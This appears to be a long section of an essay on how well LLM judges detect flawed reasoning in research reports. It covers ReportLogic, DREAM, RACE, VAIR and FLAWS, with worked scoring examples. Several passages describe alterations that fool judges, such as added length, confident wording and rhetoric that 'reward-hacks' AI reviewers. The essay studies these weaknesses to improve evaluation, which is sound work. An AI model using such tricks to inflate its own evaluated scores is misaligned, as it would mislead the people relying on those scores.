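Missing warrants were one of three recurring patterns in the reports that repeatedly lost comparisons. A market report, for example, attributed growing demand for cell-lysis devices, which break open cells in laboratories, partly to "policy support" but described no policy that would lead a laboratory to buy one. Another pattern was figures that are individually plausible but cannot all be true. A report on Chinese society divided households into nine strata and gave shares of 1%, 10% and 45% to three of them and 25% to the bottom four together. It put another stratum at about 80 million households, or 25% by its own figures, which brings the total to 106% before the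 top stratum is counted.

The remaining pattern is text that reads smoothly but doesn't advance the argument. One report advised someone considering leaving a job for a fully funded PhD at Princeton. It described the financial risks, then opened the next paragraph with "From a career development perspective" and described the benefits. It didn't specify how large the savings or how valuable the degree would have to be for the benefits to outweigh the risks. The phrase makes the second paragraph seem to continue the reasoning, but it only introduces another list.

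### Comparing a report with its altered version

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether judges noticed such defects. They sampled 300 reports and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an altered version of each. Some versions had a flaw added in one of the eight dimensions. For example, one original report on finance said that a technology could create a new market infrastructure, though "significant challenges" remained. The altered version called the new infrastructure "inevitable" and said that only minor adjustments would likely be needed.

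Other versions kept the argument and changed its presentation in one of five ways:

- repeating points in other words to make the report longer;
- adding headings, numbering and short transitions;
- adding cautious phrases and generic limitations;
- labelling existing statements as "evidence";
- rewriting existing causal links in an explicit "because" form.

Two annotators checked that each alteration affected only its target, changed as little as possible and was noticeable without being absurd. They kept an altered version only when both agreed. The judges then compared each report with its altered version, using criteria written for that pair.

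The study reports an attack success rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the alteration fooled the judge. It counts ties differently in the two tests. A tie counts as a failure by the judge when the altered report contains an injected flaw, because the judge should prefer the original. When only the presentation has changed, a tie counts as a pass, because the judge should have no preference.

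Suppose a judge prefers the original in 60 of 100 comparisons, declares a tie in 30 and prefers the altered version in 10. If the alterations are injected flaws, ties count as failures and the judge's failure rate is 40%. If they are changes of presentation, ties count as passes and the rate is 10%. A judge that always declared a tie would fail every comparison in the flaw test and pass every one in the presentation test. Both rules are reasonable, but they make the rates from the two tests not directly comparable. A high rate in the flaw test may also mean that the judge often missed the flaw and declared a tie, without ever preferring the flawed report.

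When judging injected flaws, DeepSeek-V3 failed often in nearly every dimension, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max failed much less. DeepSeek-V3 was also among the models that Dycke and Gurevych tested, so their result may partly reflect the choice of models. But the tasks also differed. A ReportLogic judge saw both versions together, with written criteria pointing to what mattered, whereas an automatic reviewer saw one long paper and had to choose what to discuss.

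OpenAI's o3, which is trained to reason at length before answering, failed unusually often when the injected flaw was a missing warrant or a break between neighbouring passages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model infers the missing link and then judges the report as if the link were there. In the price-cut report, such a judge might read "10% off lifted sales last March, so it will do so again" and supply the assumption that customers have not changed. A charitable reader does the same, but a judge that does so credits the report with reasoning it does not contain.

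This explanation is untested, but a second measure makes it more plausible. When o3 penalised a flaw, it usually marked down only the affected dimension. It therefore seemed able to locate the flaws it penalised, but more likely to leave some flaws unpenalised. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max tended to mark down several dimensions, as if an overall impression had determined the separate marks. Qwen3-Max did this even though it was good at preferring the original, so a judge can reach the right verdict and still identify the flaw poorly.

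### Length, layout and confident wording

Of the five changes in presentation, added length most consistently led judges to prefer the altered report. Headings and "evidence" labels also had some effect, and extra cautious phrases had the least. The result for length directly supports the second prediction, since the longer reports only repeated content from the originals.

The other changes are harder to interpret because ReportLogic's criteria include clear organisation and explicit reasoning. A judge that prefers the version with headings, or with a "because" where the original left the link implicit, may be applying those criteria. The alterations also sometimes changed the content. In one published example, about a period of innovation, the original lists several forces, and the altered text adds as an explanation that they "are acting together rather than in isolation".

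Judges also favor longer text outside ReportLogic. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles about science. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were on average only 13 to 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original preference may have been justified, because a few more words can add another fact.

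*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from content by comparing complete answers with padded and truncated ones. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred the padded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. A Claude model slightly preferred the unpadded ones (−0.12). All four usually rated truncated answers below complete ones, so a judge can favour padding and still detect real differences in quality.

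Zarei and colleagues also found that, with lengths equalised and ties forbidden, reversing the order of two summaries changed the winner in 24–53% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the prompt. They suspect that judges rely on position when they detect little difference in quality. Judges might rely on length in the same way. In ReportLogic's tests of presentation, both reports make the same argument, so any preference must come from something else. Such tests are good at exposing a bias but cannot show how much it matters when one report is better argued. A more demanding test would compare a short, sound report with a long, flawed one, but ReportLogic altered presentation and argument separately.

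Confident wording also influences automated judges. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to write confident and cautious versions of 504 conference submissions, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Six automatic reviewers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, consistently favoured the confident versions. Whether the English read like a native or non-native speaker's mattered much less, so a tone of certainty seems to count for more than general polish.

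The cautious versions hedged far more than the original papers, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. Some of the difference in scores could therefore be a penalty for excessive hedging rather than a reward for confidence. A hedge can also change a claim's meaning, since "may cause" asserts less than "causes". An automatic check of factual consistency gave the cautious versions the lowest marks of all the rewrites, though it still rated them close to the originals.

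*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with six kinds of rewriting. Scores depended most on how strongly a paper emphasised its evidence and novelty. More sophisticated vocabulary and sentence structure made almost no difference on average. The size and even the direction of the effects varied with the reviewer. Current judges are therefore still sensitive to form, but mainly to features that resemble signs of good research, such as prominent evidence and confident claims.

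### What changes when judges get a rubric

Zhao and colleagues tested whether telling judges which aspects of an argument to examine brings their choices closer to those of human experts. The judges compared 200 pairs of reports under three conditions, with either no rubric, fixed definitions, or criteria tailored to the pair. A judge counted as correct only if it chose the same report as the experts in both orders of presentation. Across the judges and sets of questions, agreement was lowest with no rubric, higher with the fixed definitions and highest with the tailored criteria. The models and reports were the same in all three conditions. Judges that responded only to form would not have improved, so these judges must have been able to detect differences that they had not been using.

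The rubrics also helped people agree with one another. Three trained annotators compared the same kind of pairs under each condition, and the researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed agreement between pairs of annotators and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often they used each verdict. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

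| Condition | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 70.1% | 0.37 |
| Fixed definitions | 78.7% | 0.67 |
| Tailored criteria | 81.7% | 0.71 |

Kappa nearly doubled, although observed agreement rose by less than 12 points. By the kappa formula, the agreement expected by chance was about 53% without a rubric and 37% with tailored criteria. Annotators using the rubric therefore also spread their verdicts more evenly over "A is better", "B is better" and "tie". Most of the gain came from having any definitions at all. Even with tailored criteria, annotators agreed least about internal consistency, with a kappa of 0.42. Judging it often requires comparing passages far apart in a report, as a reader must do to notice the circular argument in the price-cut report.

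Without a rubric, experts comparing two reports often disagree about which is more logical, so an automated judge that disagrees with one of them has not necessarily been misled by good style. It may have given more weight to organisation than the expert did, and less to evidence.

The judges may also have improved because they used the same tailored criteria, written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, as the experts whose verdicts served as the standard. Sharing criteria should increase agreement even if the criteria focus on the wrong things. The experiment shows that a rubric can bring judges closer to experts who use it, but not that it makes them better at identifying the stronger argument.

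Zhao and colleagues also trained their own judge, LogicJudge, from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on comparisons where o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all agreed and the verdict stayed the same when the reports swapped places. On each of three sets of questions, LogicJudge matched the experts on 73–75% of pairs, more than any other judge tested. Its lead was often small. On the set from existing deep research benchmarks, it beat Qwen3-Max by one pair out of 102.

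LogicJudge was robust to most of the alterations in the 300-report test but was still susceptible to added length. The researchers suggest that repetition makes the longer of two equivalent arguments seem easier to follow. All the judges in that test had tailored criteria, so instructing a judge to examine the argument does not stop it from favouring the longer report. A preference for length could also survive passage-by-passage judging if the judge still compares whole reports at the end.

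## The view that judges lack the right tools and questions

In ReportLogic, judges agreed with human experts more often when given criteria written for the specific question, so some missed flaws may result from the judge's instructions. In February 2026, Ben Avraham and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, argued more broadly that a judge that only reads the report and relies on its training can't adequately check the report's facts and reasoning. Their alternative, DREAM, uses a model with search tools to write probing questions and investigate the answers. They tested it on sound and flawed versions of the same reports.

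### Matching the evaluator to the author

A research agent searches the web, compares conflicting sources and takes account of the date, but most LLM judges do none of this. Ben Avraham and colleagues call this a capability mismatch. They propose capability parity, the principle that an evaluator should have abilities similar to the research agent's, including retrieving, verifying and reasoning over information.

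To support this diagnosis, the team had language models extract 48 criteria from the code and documentation of four deep research benchmarks. The criteria fell into four groups: presentation, compliance with the task, analytical depth and quality of sources. The benchmarks covered presentation and compliance extensively, but they seldom checked directly whether claims were true or up to date, or whether the reasoning held up against outside evidence. A fluent, well-cited report can therefore score highly despite bad facts or logic, an effect the team calls the "Mirage of Synthesis". *RubricAtlas* (October 2026), a more recent benchmark, still has two models judge 989 reports without web access.

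The case for giving a judge the same tools as the report's writer is strongest when the report depends on events after the judge's training, because the judge cannot know about them without looking them up. The case is weaker for faults visible in the text, such as contradictions, which a judge can find without those tools.

DREAM's own design gives each metric the simplest evaluator that can handle it. A model without tools scores the quality of the writing, while an agent with search scores the reasoning. Matching the evaluator's abilities to the property being measured is easier to defend than matching them to those of the report's author, but it leaves open whether finding reasoning flaws requires search.

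### How Reasoning Quality works

DREAM's metric for arguments, Reasoning Quality, has two phases. In the first, an agent sees the research question but not the report. It searches the web and, where useful, repositories of papers and code, then writes challenging questions about the subject. Each question comes with a checking plan in three parts:

1. which chains of reasoning to extract from the report;
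2. what outside evidence to look up;
3. how to compare the two.

In the second phase, an agent with search tools follows these plans. The report starts with ten points, and the agent deducts points for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence. Ben Avraham and colleagues don't describe a fixed deduction for each fault, so the agent must judge how many points to deduct.

For the price-cut report, the agent might ask what evidence supports the estimate of how strongly customers respond to price. It could plan to extract every passage that gives a reason for that estimate, look up published elasticities for similar goods, and check whether the report's figure comes from observed sales. Extracting the passages would put the two halves of the circular argument side by side, making the circularity much easier to see.

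The search step could help or mislead the agent. If published elasticities for such goods are around 0.7, the agent has good reason to doubt the forecast. If they are around 2, it might treat the report's figure as confirmed and deduct nothing, even though the report's argument is still circular. It would then be crediting the report with evidence that the agent itself had found. OpenAI's o3 may have made a similar mistake in ReportLogic when it overlooked missing warrants.

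The questions also limit what the agent looks for. The agent writes them before seeing the report, so they may not cover the passage that contains a flaw. For example, a question about customers would not lead the agent to a circular argument about how competitors will respond.

Ben Avraham and colleagues asked experts and non-experts to rate the questions and plans, which were written in three ways: by a language model answering in one step, by an agent working in several steps without search, and by the full agent with search. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

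| Writer of the questions | Relevance | Verifiability | Clarity | Validity of plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in one step | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Agent without search | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Agent with search | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Working in several steps accounted for most of the improvement in the plans, from 0.70 to 0.92, and search added only 0.07. Search did more for verifiability, which the raters' instructions defined as whether accessible evidence or well-defined logic could settle the question. An agent that has just found such evidence has an advantage on that measure. The human raters thought the questions were good, but the study did not test whether better-rated questions catch more flaws.

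### The test with ten pairs of reports

For the main test of reasoning, the team chose ten questions that require several steps of analysis. These included the price-cut question and questions about how a heatwave next month would affect ice cream demand, how renewable energy would change global oil demand over ten years, and which assumptions matter most in predicting emergency department waiting times.

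Smolagents' Open Deep Research wrote two reports on each question from identical source materials. One followed standard analytical practice. The other contained deliberately injected flaws, which included unsupported causal claims, circular arguments, false equivalences and cherry-picked evidence, but was meant to be just as fluent. This produced 20 reports in ten matched pairs. The team scored every report with both Reasoning Quality and RACE, the method from *DeepResearch Bench*, and calculated how far the score fell within each pair:

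relative fall = (score of sound report − score of flawed report) / score of sound report.

Under Reasoning Quality, flawed reports typically scored 40.1% lower than their sound counterparts. A drop of that size would take a report from 64 out of 100, the average for Smolagents' system on *DeepResearch Bench* questions, to about 38. Under RACE, the flawed reports typically scored only 9.1% lower, and several scored higher than their sound counterparts. Ben Avraham and colleagues conclude that RACE detects bad reasoning weakly and inconsistently, and that Reasoning Quality detects it reliably.

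The two percentages are hard to compare because the metrics use different scales. A Reasoning Quality score comes directly from the points the agent deducts for bad reasoning. RACE combines marks for many qualities and then compares the total with another report's.

### How RACE calculates a score

RACE's judge sets a weight W for each of the four dimensions, averaging over several attempts, and a weight w for each criterion, so that the weights within a dimension add up to 1. It gives a mark s from 0 to 10 on every criterion. With d for the dimension and k for the criterion, the report's weighted mark is

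T = Σ_d W_d × (Σ_k w_dk × s_dk).

The reference's mark, R, comes from the same sum, and the final score is T / (T + R).

The weights vary with the task. In the prompt that Du and colleagues give the judge, the worked example is a study of whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars. The weights in that example are 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for depth, 0.20 for instruction-following and 0.15 for readability. Reasoning belongs mainly under depth, which the prompt also calls insight and defines as the "depth, originality, logic, and value of the analysis and conclusions". Logic is therefore one of several qualities that share about a third of the total weight here.

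A model removes a report's citations, footnotes and reference list before the judge reads it, because Du and colleagues found that long or complex citations can disrupt the scoring. The judge still sees any evidence described in the text, but it can't tell whether the writer cited a price test for a claim like "Demand is elastic", so it loses one clue to which claims have support. FACT checks the citations separately, so neither method examines the whole argument together with its sources.

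RACE agrees well with people when it compares reports from different systems. Du and colleagues had experts score reports by four systems on 50 tasks in Chinese. RACE and the experts preferred the same report in 71.3% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another in 68.4%. Without the reference report, RACE's agreement with the experts fell to 66.6%. But these reports can differ in coverage, organisation and much else, so a method can rank them well and still be poor at comparing two reports that differ mainly in their reasoning.

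The judge has also changed since the DREAM paper. Du and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5.5 in May 2026 because Google was retiring the older model, and *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) reports RACE scores from the new judge. GPT-5.5 may notice more flaws, but the effect of bad reasoning on the final score would still depend on RACE's weights and its comparison with a reference report.

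### How a large penalty becomes a small drop

The marks in this illustration are invented. Suppose that a sound report and the reference both get 8 in every dimension, so that the sound report's score is 8 / (8 + 8) = 0.5. The flawed version loses 40% of its mark for depth, which has a weight of 0.35, and nothing elsewhere. Its depth mark falls from 8 to 4.8, and its weighted mark is

T = 0.65 × 8 + 0.35 × 4.8 = 6.88.

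The final score is 6.88 / (6.88 + 8) ≈ 0.462, only about 7.5% below 0.5. In this example, the judge's penalty for the flaw is about as large as the average Reasoning Quality penalty, but most of it is lost when the final score is calculated.

The weighting reduces the fall from 40% to 14%, and the comparison with the reference then roughly halves it. If a report starts with the same weighted mark as its reference and that mark falls by a fraction x, the report's final score falls by x / (2 − x). Even if the judge cut all of the report's marks by 40%, the final score would fall by only 25%.

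By the same formula, a 9.1% fall in the final score corresponds to a fall of about 17% in the weighted mark. If the judge marked down only depth, which has a weight of 0.35, it must have cut the depth mark by almost half. RACE's average result is therefore compatible with a judge that detected the flaws and penalised them severely.

This explanation depends on details that Ben Avraham and colleagues do not give: whether the 9.1% refers to the overall score or to one dimension, which model acted as RACE's judge, and which reports served as references. If the figure is for depth alone, the other dimensions did not dilute it, and the judge cut the depth mark by only about 17%. RACE's judge could also have detected very little. If the only criterion about logic carries a quarter of the weight for depth, and the judge cuts only that mark by 40%, the overall score falls by less than 2%. The judge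 records a mark and a short analysis for every criterion, so anyone repeating the experiment could check which explanation is right.

A fall of 9% is also fairly large by RACE's standards. From a starting score of 50, it is about 4.6 points. In the original results from Du and colleagues, Google's system scored 48.9, OpenAI's 47.0 and Perplexity's 42.3, so a consistent fall of 4.6 points would have put Google's system well behind OpenAI's. The average drop is therefore weaker evidence against RACE than the reversals, in which the flawed report scored higher.

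### Why some flawed reports scored higher

If the judge gives the flawed report a lower mark for depth and leaves all other marks unchanged, the flawed report gets a lower final score, although a small weight on depth makes the difference small. The flawed report can score higher only if it gains marks on other criteria or if the judge marks the reference lower when comparing the two.

The two versions may have differed in more than their reasoning. Ben Avraham and colleagues describe generating two variants of each report from the same sources, but they don't say that the variants matched sentence by sentence outside the flaws. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) instead edits one passage at a time and leaves the rest unchanged. Without that restriction, a flawed report might also cover more topics or be better organised, and so deserve higher marks.

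Judges might also prefer some reports because of their flaws. A report that leaves out contrary evidence can give a clearer and more confident answer, and the automatic reviewers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested preferred confident papers. If this explains the reversals, they would support the view that judges reward form over argument.

Chance could also account for some of the reversals. In another of the team's experiments, RACE gave 20 up-to-date reports by Smolagents' system an average of 50.0 for comprehensiveness, but individual scores ranged from 46.8 to 55.6, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If the overall scores of the sound and flawed reports varied independently by the same amount, the drop in the illustration, from 50 to 46.2, would become a rise in about one pair in eight. Ten pairs would usually contain one or two reversals, and three or more about 12%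 of the time.

This estimate is rough, because the spread comes from different questions and from a single dimension. It suggests that dilution can contribute to reversals indirectly, by making the penalty for a flaw so small that ordinary variation outweighs it. A judge could therefore produce the pattern that Ben Avraham and colleagues found without preferring bad reasoning. Someone using RACE to choose between two reports could still pick the flawed one.

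### Questions or search tools

Ben Avraham and colleagues attribute the missed flaws to judges' lack of tools and reasoning abilities, but Reasoning Quality differs from RACE in several ways at once. Its evaluator can search, has probing questions and plans for checking the answers, deducts points for faults in reasoning, and does not compare the report with a reference. Setting aside the differences in scoring, the experiment covered two of four possible combinations:

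| | Judge reads only the report | Judge can search |
|---|---|---|
| General criteria | RACE | Not tested |
| Probing questions and checking plans | Not tested | Reasoning Quality |

To test whether search made the difference, someone would have to give an evaluator the same questions and plans with search switched off. If its scores still fell by about 40%, the questions and scoring alone could explain the result.

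Search should help least with circular arguments, because the report contains everything an evaluator needs to find them. A search could show whether the elasticity in the price-cut report is 2, but the argument would be circular either way. An evaluator can also find many unsupported causal claims without search, by checking whether the report gives a reason to believe that one thing caused another.

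Search should help judges more with cherry-picking, because the omitted evidence is outside the report. False equivalence falls in between, because detecting it requires background knowledge that the judge may already have from training.

Separate results for each type of flaw would help explain the gap between the metrics. If Reasoning Quality did better mainly on cherry-picked evidence, that would suggest search matters, but if it did better mainly on circular arguments, better questions would be the more likely explanation. Ben Avraham and colleagues report only the combined results, and ten pairs would have been too few for a reliable breakdown anyway. If every flawed report had contained one flaw, there would have been only two or three examples of each type.

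The scoring rules also gave Reasoning Quality an advantage. Its agent deducts points for unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence, which closely match two of the four types of injected flaw, and a circular argument is easy to class as a logical gap. RACE's judge had no comparable list. A metric for reasoning should check for such errors, but giving the same list to a judge without tools would be a fairer test of whether search helps.

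Reasoning Quality scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the flaws. The experiment had no control with harmless edits, so part of the 40% could reflect other differences between the two versions. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. When the team replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek-V3.2, Tongyi Deep Research's Reasoning Quality score on *DeepResearch Bench* rose from 41 to 56, although the ranking of the three systems stayed the same. The team does not report trying a second judge on the injected flaws.

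Ten pairs can still provide good evidence if the results all agree. If flawed and sound reports were equally likely to score higher, the sound one would win all ten comparisons only once in 1,024 experiments. Falls centred on 40% are therefore unlikely to be chance, provided they were as consistent as Ben Avraham and colleagues describe. The RACE result is less clear. If three of the ten pairs were reversals, a simple test that counts wins and losses would give a p-value of 0.34. That could mean the flaws had no effect on RACE scores, or that they had a real effect that ten pairs are too few to establish.

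### False claims with faithful citations

Another of the team's experiments shows the need for outside evidence more clearly. They collected 15 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim on the same subject, and gave every claim a web page that supported it. In one pair, the false claim was that engine oil needs changing every 3,000 miles, and the true claim was that modern cars using synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000 miles between changes. The team then replaced a growing share of the true claims with false ones and scored each set of 15 with FACT and with DREAM's Factuality metric.

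FACT's score stayed at about 100% throughout, while the Factuality score fell almost in line with the rising share of false claims. FACT's result follows from the test's design, because the team had chosen pages that supported the claims. Nothing in the claims or the pages showed that the information was false, so an evaluator needed outside knowledge to detect it. With a circular argument, by contrast, the evidence of the flaw is in the text.

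To score a whole report, Factuality extracts its 30 most important factual claims. A model writes neutral search queries, such as "current inflation rate" instead of "inflation dropped to 2%", to avoid finding only pages that agree with the claim. It then looks separately for supporting and opposing passages and labels each claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If S, P and C are the numbers of supported, partly supported and contradicted claims, the score is

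(S + 0.5P) / (S + P + C).

The score excludes unverifiable claims, so a report with 10 supported claims, 2 contradicted ones and 18 unverifiable ones would score 83%. In the price-cut report, the forecast for next month would probably be unverifiable and therefore excluded. Even an evaluator that searches can thus miss the circular argument if it only checks individual facts.

The experiment with false claims doesn't show how much search itself contributed, because the team did not test a judge that was asked whether the claims were true but could not search. Some of the claims are well-known myths: that the Earth is a stationary plane, that people use only 10% of their brains, and that the Moon landings were staged. A model could reject these from memory if asked whether they were true, but FACT does not include that question.

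### Where search clearly helps

Search has a clearer advantage when the facts are recent. Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 questions with fast-changing answers, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. For each question, Smolagents' system wrote one report with current information, as of December 2025, one with only information available by January 2025, and one with only information available by January 2024. The team compared two of RACE's dimensions with DREAM's Key-Information Coverage, which measures coverage of important facts. The table gives average scores.

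| Metric | Current | January 2025 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, comprehensiveness | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| RACE, depth | 50.5 | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| Key-Information Coverage | 79.4 | 44.8 | 22.3 |

RACE's comprehensiveness score did not fall when the information was almost a year old. On a question about the current pope and his policies, it rose from 48.3 to 53.8, although the older report's information predated May 2025, when Leo XIV succeeded Francis. Key-Information Coverage fell from 64 to 0.

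To score these reports for Key-Information Coverage, an agent with search first found the essential facts and turned each into a yes-or-no question. A plain language model without search then answered the questions from the report. For the TikTok report, RACE's criteria included whether it gave the exact initial deadline for the sale of the company's American operations and explained any extensions. DREAM's questions included whether it gave the current deadline as January 23, 2026. A report with old information could satisfy RACE's criterion but not DREAM's. Search was useful in this experiment because it produced better questions, which a judge without tools could then apply.

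*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the effects of questions and tools. The researchers generated pairs of long factual answers, introduced errors into one answer in each pair, and asked judges to pick the better one. With a simple prompt and no search, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A more detailed prompt, which told GPT-4o to write its own answer first, raised this to 78%, still without search. When the researchers added a tool that checked facts on the web, the system built on the simple prompt scored 81% and the one built on the detailed prompt scored 80%.

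Better instructions therefore produced most of the improvement that search did, even though the errors were factual. The comparison is imperfect because both systems with search used the same procedure to reach a verdict and fell back on their original prompt only when no tool seemed useful, which would explain why their results were almost identical. The models are also old, and GPT-4o may already have learned many of the facts in training. In tests on facts, coding and mathematics, tools improved the judges' performance in many cases but not all.

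Findeis and colleagues did not inject circular arguments. But if a better prompt can nearly match search at catching factual errors, it could plausibly do as well or better at catching circularity, which is visible in the report itself. This assumes the judge can follow the argument once told what to look for.

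## The view that models are poor at checking reasoning

Another view is that language models are worse at checking reasoning than at producing it, so they often can't follow an argument even when told what to look for. If so, a better prompt wouldn't help a model judge in those cases. Rubrics and search tools would prevent some mistakes, but only a different model could avoid the others.

This view contradicts the common assumption that models are better at checking outputs than at producing them. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), researchers usually use the term "generation-verification gap" for cases where this is true. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a gap. Anyone who can check answers can also produce one by proposing candidates and testing each, so producing an answer is harder only because of the search. For example, checking a completed sudoku is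 easier than filling in an empty one. But checking a sudoku involves only the answer, which is a different task from checking whether a written argument supports its conclusion, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

A model judging a solution can catch much bad reasoning without reading it closely, by solving the problem itself and rejecting the solution if the answers differ. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) blocks this shortcut with VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), a dataset of 1,001 solutions to school and competition maths problems, all with correct answers but flawed reasoning.

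| Flaw | What the researchers changed | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Removed a fact from the problem that the solution relies on | 258 |
| Missing step | Removed an essential step from the solution | 228 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Circular reasoning | Replaced the derivation with text that asserts or restates the answer | 256 |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the circular solutions, with instructions to sound authoritative and avoid real calculation. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. Gemini cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and wrote that there must be 20 trucks because 20 is the number that satisfies the conditions.

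Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, using a rubric and six worked examples. Any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw, whatever reason the model gave. The models also solved the original problems and graded two control sets, one of sound solutions and one of flawed solutions with wrong answers. For comparison, 195 American adults did all four tasks on a smaller set of problems.

| Task | Models | People |
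|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Give a sound solution full marks | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Mark down a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Mark down a flawed solution with a correct answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

The models marked down nearly every solution with a wrong answer, so general leniency can't explain why they missed flaws in the VAIR solutions. OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of those flaws, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine models, caught 83.4%.

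People were only 6 points worse at catching these flaws than at solving problems, whereas even Fable 5 was at least 11 points worse. But the comparison favours people, because they saw only primary-school problems, while much of the models' test consisted of competition problems, on which the models did worse. Fable 5 still caught a larger share of the flaws than people did, and it marked down fewer than 10% of sound solutions, compared with 17% for people. It may be worse at checking reasoning than at solving problems, but it is better at both than the average participant.

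### Circular solutions and missing steps

The models caught most of the circular solutions. Many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did badly on missing steps, where people also scored close to chance. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in a process reward model, a model trained to score each step of a solution. It caught 91.0% of the circular solutions but only 49.1% of those with a missing step.

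A model's overall score can therefore hide large differences in how often it catches each kind of flaw. Circular solutions make up about a quarter of VAIR. If GPT-5 caught 95% of them, for example, its overall score of 51.6% would mean it caught only about 37% of the rest.

These circular solutions are probably easier to catch than the circular argument in the price-cut report. They are short, full of invented principles and contain almost no calculation, so a judge could mark them down for their style alone. Some just assert the answer, which is a different fault from circularity. The price-cut report uses ordinary business language, and the two halves of its circular argument are pages apart.

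The low scores for missing steps may partly reflect a disagreement about standards. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The altered solution gives the 40 miles remaining after the first stop, then the 25 miles between the stops, but omits the step of subtracting 15 from 40. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but gave full marks on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction mentally. Many teachers might do the same. The rubric penalised "logical leaps", but none of the six worked examples showed a missing step.

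### How a correct answer can hide a flaw

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the problem to answer confirmation bias, in which a correct answer makes a model more likely to accept the reasoning that led to it. They looked for this bias in the models' written reasoning and in their internal activity.

Claude Haiku 5.5 classified the models' written reasoning by how they approached the task. Models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched and missed the flaw. In other cases, they went through the solution step by step and noticed something odd, but invented a justification for it. GPT-6 Astra did this with the circular solution about Jeff's trucks. It credited the student with an equation the student never wrote, t + 2t = 60, and gave full marks. Similarly, o3 seemed to supply missing links when judging research reports. The labels are approximate, because Haiku agreed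 with human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 100 and saw just a summary of the reasoning for some models.

A second analysis used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. The researchers trained a probe on sound solutions that a model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the probe distinguished new examples of these two groups with about 89% accuracy. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted, the probe's accuracy fell below 50%, and adding such solutions to its training data raised that accuracy only to about chance. The model therefore doesn't seem to have represented these flaws internally when it accepted the solutions, at least not in a form that a simple probe can detect. As the model reasoned, the probe's estimated probability that a solution was valid rose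 from about 50% to more than 80% just before the verdict.

To test whether the answer caused the verdict, the researchers added 1 to the answer in each flawed solution that a model had accepted. They recorded the model's internal activity at this wrong answer, then inserted that activity while the model graded the solution with its original answer. The verdict changed in 80.5% of cases for the smallest model tested and in 52.2% and 55.6% for two larger ones.

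This is good evidence that the answer influences the verdict, but weaker evidence that the models would check the reasoning properly without that influence. In one published example, the inserted activity made the model read a coefficient of 21 as 22. The model then rejected the solution because 22 was wrong, and did not flag the empty reasoning.

Sun and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, since developers often reward models for correct final answers and not for checking steps, but they did not test this. They also studied only mathematics. Many research questions have no known answer for a judge to confirm, although a judge may already believe a report's conclusion. A judge could also make a similar mistake by redoing a report's arithmetic instead of checking its argument. In the price-cut report, an elasticity of 2 and a 10% cut do give a 20% rise, but the argument is circular.

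### One error in a whole paper

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested models on texts closer in length to a research report. They took papers from a major machine-learning conference and had GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro identify each paper's main claims. The same model then altered one or more passages to undermine a claim. It had to introduce a conceptual error that a reader could detect from the paper alone. The benchmark has 713 paper-error pairs. Human annotators checked a sample of 58 errors and accepted 57.

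Five models were then told to look for errors in each paper and list up to ten passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, but its first choice was the injected error in only 9.0% of papers. The error was among its first three choices in 19.2% of papers and among all ten in 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the error in 19.8% of papers, perhaps partly because it usually listed only about four passages.

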